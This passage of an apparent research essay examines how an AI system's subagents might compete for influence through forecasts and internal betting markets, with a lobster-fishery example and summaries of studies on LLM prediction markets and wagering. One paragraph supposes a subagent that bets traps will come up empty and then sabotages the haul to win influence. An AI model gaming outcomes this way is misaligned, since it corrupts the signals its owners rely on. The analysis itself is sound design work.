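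If forecasts about traps and pain depend on the same skill, it is reasonable to think that a subagent with a good record on traps probably has good judgement about lobsters in general. But the formula assumes this connection without checking for it. It treats each subagent's beliefs as a package, so evidence against one belief counts against all of them. A statistician could instead consider all four combinations of the two beliefs about traps and the two about pain. If the four start out equally likely, the trap results change the forecast for traps but leave the chance of pain at 50%.

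In an internal market, the subagents would have little reason to bet on whether lobsters feel pain, because nobody could collect the winnings. They would probably also neglect bets that take a long time to settle. The trading agent in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* only considers markets that close in 2 to 14 days, because longer bets would tie up its money. A budget locked into a one-year bet could instead back 26 two-week bets in a row.

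### Losing goals along with forecasts

When the welfare subagent loses influence because of its trap forecasts, the system also stops acting on that subagent's concern for suffering. The main argument for allowing this, as with Alice and Bob's cake, is that both subagents might agree to it in advance. Each expects the trap results to prove it right, so both would rather have influence depend on those results than compromise by stunning half of the batches.

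A subagent with false beliefs may also pursue even its own goals badly. For instance, if the welfare subagent is wrong about how stunning works, it may choose a method that makes the lobsters suffer more.

The argument against this is that trap results don't show how much suffering matters. The subagents' agreement is also weak support, because it rests on conflicting forecasts, as Alice and Bob's did. The welfare subagent's goal may also represent something the system's owners never meant to put at risk. If it represented a legal requirement, for example, a mistake about traps would make the system stop obeying the law on the first day.

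A designer could avoid this by fixing the weights on goals and letting only the forecasts compete. If each goal's weight is fixed at one-half, the value of stunning is 50 (half of 100) times the chance of pain, and the cost is 5 (half of 10). Even if the system adopts the sales subagent's forecast of 20%, the value is 10, so it keeps stunning. Fixing the weights also answers the worry about false beliefs, because the system would pursue the welfare subagent's goal using better forecasts. However, the system would pass up some deals that its subagents want, such as Alice and Bob's bet on the colour of the cake.

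### Subagents with fixed weights

A system can also fix the weights on both goals and forecasts. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, model a neural network as a group of subagents whose weights don't depend on their track records. The network combines their probabilities by logarithmic pooling:

P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ · P₂(o)^β₂ · …

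where Pᵢ(o) is subagent i's probability for outcome o, and the weights βᵢ add up to 1. Lee and colleagues chose this rule because a language model produces a score for each possible next word and converts the scores into probabilities. If each part of the network adds to the scores, its effect is to multiply the probabilities.

With equal weights, the fishery's two subagents would together put the chance of a lobster at 55.05%, however many traps the crews checked. The system would lose 0.0051 per trap compared with a correct forecast, about a quarter of what the welfare subagent loses alone. It would also keep its estimate of the chance of pain at 50%. Selection would correct the trap forecast, but only by also discarding the welfare subagent's view of pain.

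In the main version of this model, a subagent's probabilities are also its goals, and its utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome. Suppose two subagents each give 70% to the same outcome, 29.9% to their own second choice and 0.1% to the other's second choice. Logarithmic pooling gives the shared favourite 95.3%. Each subagent's expected utility rises from −0.62 under its own probabilities to −0.53 under the pool.

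Simple averaging would leave the favourite at 70% and give each second choice 15%, lowering each subagent's expected utility to −1.47. Lee and colleagues prove that simple averaging can never make some subagents better off without making others worse off, and they compare it to picking one subagent at random to be dictator. Logarithmic pooling can make every subagent better off when there are three or more possible outcomes. With only two outcomes, it can't make one of two subagents with different beliefs better off without making the other worse off.

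Selection would be hard to justify for subagents whose probabilities may reflect their goals. A subagent may give insults a low probability because it dislikes them, not because it expects them to be rare. A system that reduced that subagent's influence every time someone was insulted would be penalizing it for its goal.

### Patience, income and the size of the stakes

Subagents with different goals may also differ in patience. One that handles today's orders may care little about next year, while one that maintains the boats may care a lot. If their daily discount factors are 0.95 and 0.97, influence in the planner's equation shifts towards the more patient one by about 2.1% a day. The welfare subagent loses about that much on a single trap, so with a thousand traps a day, patience would hardly matter. Greater patience could keep a bad forecaster influential only if bets settled rarely.

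Impatience could do more damage in an internal market if subagents have to pay to influence decisions, because one that spends heavily today will have less to bet tomorrow. Like an impatient trader, it could lose nearly all its budget even if its forecasts are accurate. A designer could prevent this by giving subagents influence according to their budgets without charging them to use it, so that they lose budget only through bad bets.

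Selection can also fail if subagents gain influence from outside the system. Retraining might strengthen a subagent for reasons unrelated to its forecasts, or a developer might regularly add influence to a subagent whose goal the system should keep. But occasional help does little if bets settle quickly. If the developer raises the welfare subagent's influence to 5% each morning, that influence will typically fall below 1% after about 81 traps.

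A reserve that the subagent can't bet would protect it better, much as a borrowing limit protects a trader. With a reserve of 12% of all influence, the welfare subagent would always have enough influence to ensure that the system keeps stunning lobsters.

If every new subagent receives the same starting budget, a subagent could also gain influence by copying itself, without forecasting anything. One remedy is to make the copies share the original's weight. Lee and colleagues prove that under logarithmic pooling, splitting a subagent this way doesn't change the network's output, provided that the parts together reproduce the original's probabilities.

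The market theorem also assumes that total resources are bounded. Influence weights add up to 1, but the resources they control may grow, and a subagent with little influence can still determine a decision if its stake is large enough. If stunning were worth 8,000 units to the welfare subagent instead of 80, the system would typically continue stunning for about 328 traps instead of 102. To affect the decision permanently, the welfare subagent would need its stake to grow by about 2.1% per trap relative to the sales subagent's. Such growth is implausible at a thousand traps a day, but less so for a system that rapidly takes on more responsibilities and rarely settles a bet.

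### When all the forecasters make the same mistakes

Selection among subagents requires events that they disagree about, and subagents built from the same model may disagree rarely. Selection could therefore be slow even though AI systems can forecast far more events than people can.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which ten copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, traded on the answers to 50 questions. Each copy started with $100 and kept its wealth between questions, so accurate copies could accumulate more money. But the copies' errors had a correlation of about 0.70, which made the ten equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy alone.

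Such a correlation leaves fewer questions on which selection can tell agents apart. If two agents are each wrong on 30% of questions and their errors are independent, exactly one of them is wrong on 42% of questions. With a correlation of 0.70, that falls to about 13%, so among fifty questions, about 6 distinguish the agents instead of 21. If the agents are identical copies, neither is more accurate in the long run, and any difference in their wealth comes from luck.

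Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a stage of training that steers a model towards answers people prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Agents from different model families had a correlation of only 0.40, so selection would probably have more variation to act on in a mixed group. The questions came from a test about common misconceptions, which may have made the errors more similar than they would be on other questions.

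### Language models that bet

Few experiments have tested whether wealth moves to the most accurate AI agents. Perhaps the most direct is in Qian's *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), where three copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 bet against each other for 40 rounds. In each round, they divided their wealth between eight possible states, and those who had bet on the right state shared the pool in proportion to their bets on it. All three received the same clue about the state, but one copy's sensor was always right, another's was wrong 10% of the time and the third's was wrong 25% of the time. In all five runs, the copy with the perfect sensor ended with at least 99.9% of the wealth.

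The theorems predict this, but Qian's market was an easy test. Every bet settled immediately, nobody consumed anything or received new money, and the agents couldn't affect the state. The differences in information were also very large. If each copy bets according to its information, the one with the perfect sensor gains 0.325 per round on its closest rival, about 16 times what the sales subagent gains per trap. The odds would typically reach 1,000 to 1 in about 21 rounds.

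In a second market, two copies received identical clues, so they should have ended up equally rich. They did in two of the four runs that Qian could score, but in the other two their wealth was split 75 to 25 and 37.5 to 62.5. Qian explains that the copies often staked everything on their favoured states, so a single round of different bets could make their wealth permanently unequal. Smaller stakes might have prevented this.

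Wealth can also change for reasons unrelated to forecasting. In Qian's first attempt at the market, the software could read only 36% of the bets, because many of the copies reached their length limit before stating one. The software replaced the missing bets with even splits, which produced the changes in wealth. Qian noticed the fault and repeated the experiment with clearer instructions. A system that assigned influence by budget could likewise mistakenly reward subagents for finishing on time.

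Accurate models can also bet badly. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) asked three models to predict whether other models would answer maths questions correctly, and to stake imaginary coins at even odds. The models bet against the house, so no wealth moved between them. Larger stakes did signal confidence, since 168 of the 170 bets of at least 40,000 coins were right, compared with 74% of bets of 1,000 coins or less. But Grok 4 was right 82.2% of the time and turned a million coins into 6.3 million on average, while Qwen 3 Max was right 81.9% of the time and ended with 8.2 million. With only three runs each, this could be chance, but it shows that a ranking by wealth can differ from a ranking by accuracy.

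Wagers can also assign influence without letting past winners take over. In Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, each model reports a forecast and a wager, and the wagers serve as weights for combining the forecasts. In one version, a model's payoff is

wager × ( own score − others' average score − c × wager )

where c is a constant that discourages large wagers. The best wager is the model's expected advantage over the others divided by 2c, or zero if it expects no advantage. The models learn from past payoffs when they are likely to have one.

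Luo and colleagues tested this with four copies of a medical language model. For each question, they gave a relevant research abstract to one copy picked at random. Weighting the four copies equally gave the right answer 71.7% of the time. Weighting them by their wagers raised this to 87.0%, almost as high as the accuracy of a copy that always had the abstract.

Influence therefore moved to the informed copy, but the wagers started over with each question, so no copy lost its influence permanently. With similar wagers, the welfare subagent could learn to stake little on questions about traps and still influence the answers to questions about pain. But it could learn how much to stake on pain only if someone could determine the correct answers to those questions. None of these betting experiments tested what happens to a model's goals when it loses its money.

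### When influence changes the outcome

The basic market theorems treat the true probabilities as given, whatever the traders believe. Norman (2020), in *Market Selection with an Endogenous State*, drops this assumption. In his example, two equally patient traders with logarithmic utility bet on whether the next state will be 0 or 1. One trader gives state 0 a 60% chance, and the other gives state 1 a 60% chance. Neither knows that the state depends on their wealth. Whichever state the average belief favours, when weighted by wealth, has a true probability of 60%.

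Whichever trader is richer therefore has correct beliefs. If the first state is 0, the trader who favours it gets 60% of the consumption and then has about a 73% chance of eventually owning nearly everything. If the first state is 1, the other trader has the advantage, so nobody could have said in advance which belief was more accurate.

AI systems seem especially likely to have this problem, because the subagents' influence determines what the system does, which affects what it observes. Suppose that 50% of the traps in the near fishing grounds catch a lobster, compared with 60% in the far grounds. The sales subagent would fish the near grounds to save fuel, and the welfare subagent would fish the far ones. If the sales subagent starts with more influence, the boats stay near the shore and its forecast of 50% looks right. If the welfare subagent had been in charge, its forecast of 60% would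 have been right.

The system could avoid this by asking for a separate forecast for each fishing ground. The subagents might then find that they agree. Critch and Russell's formula already works this way.

Separate forecasts help less if subagents in an internal market can act on their own. On a lobster boat, for example, a subagent that controls the winch could bet that the traps will come up empty, then haul them so roughly that the lobsters escape. It would gain influence because it knew its own plans, even if it understood lobsters no better than the other subagents did.

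The designer's rules may sometimes determine which self-fulfilling belief wins. Norman also studies an economy where people's expectations help determine inflation. It can settle at the central bank's target or in a liquidity trap, where interest rates are stuck at zero. He finds that under a plausible form of inflation targeting, selection favours the target. Similarly, the fishery's owner could require some fishing in both grounds, so that the more influential subagent couldn't prevent the system from testing the other's forecast.
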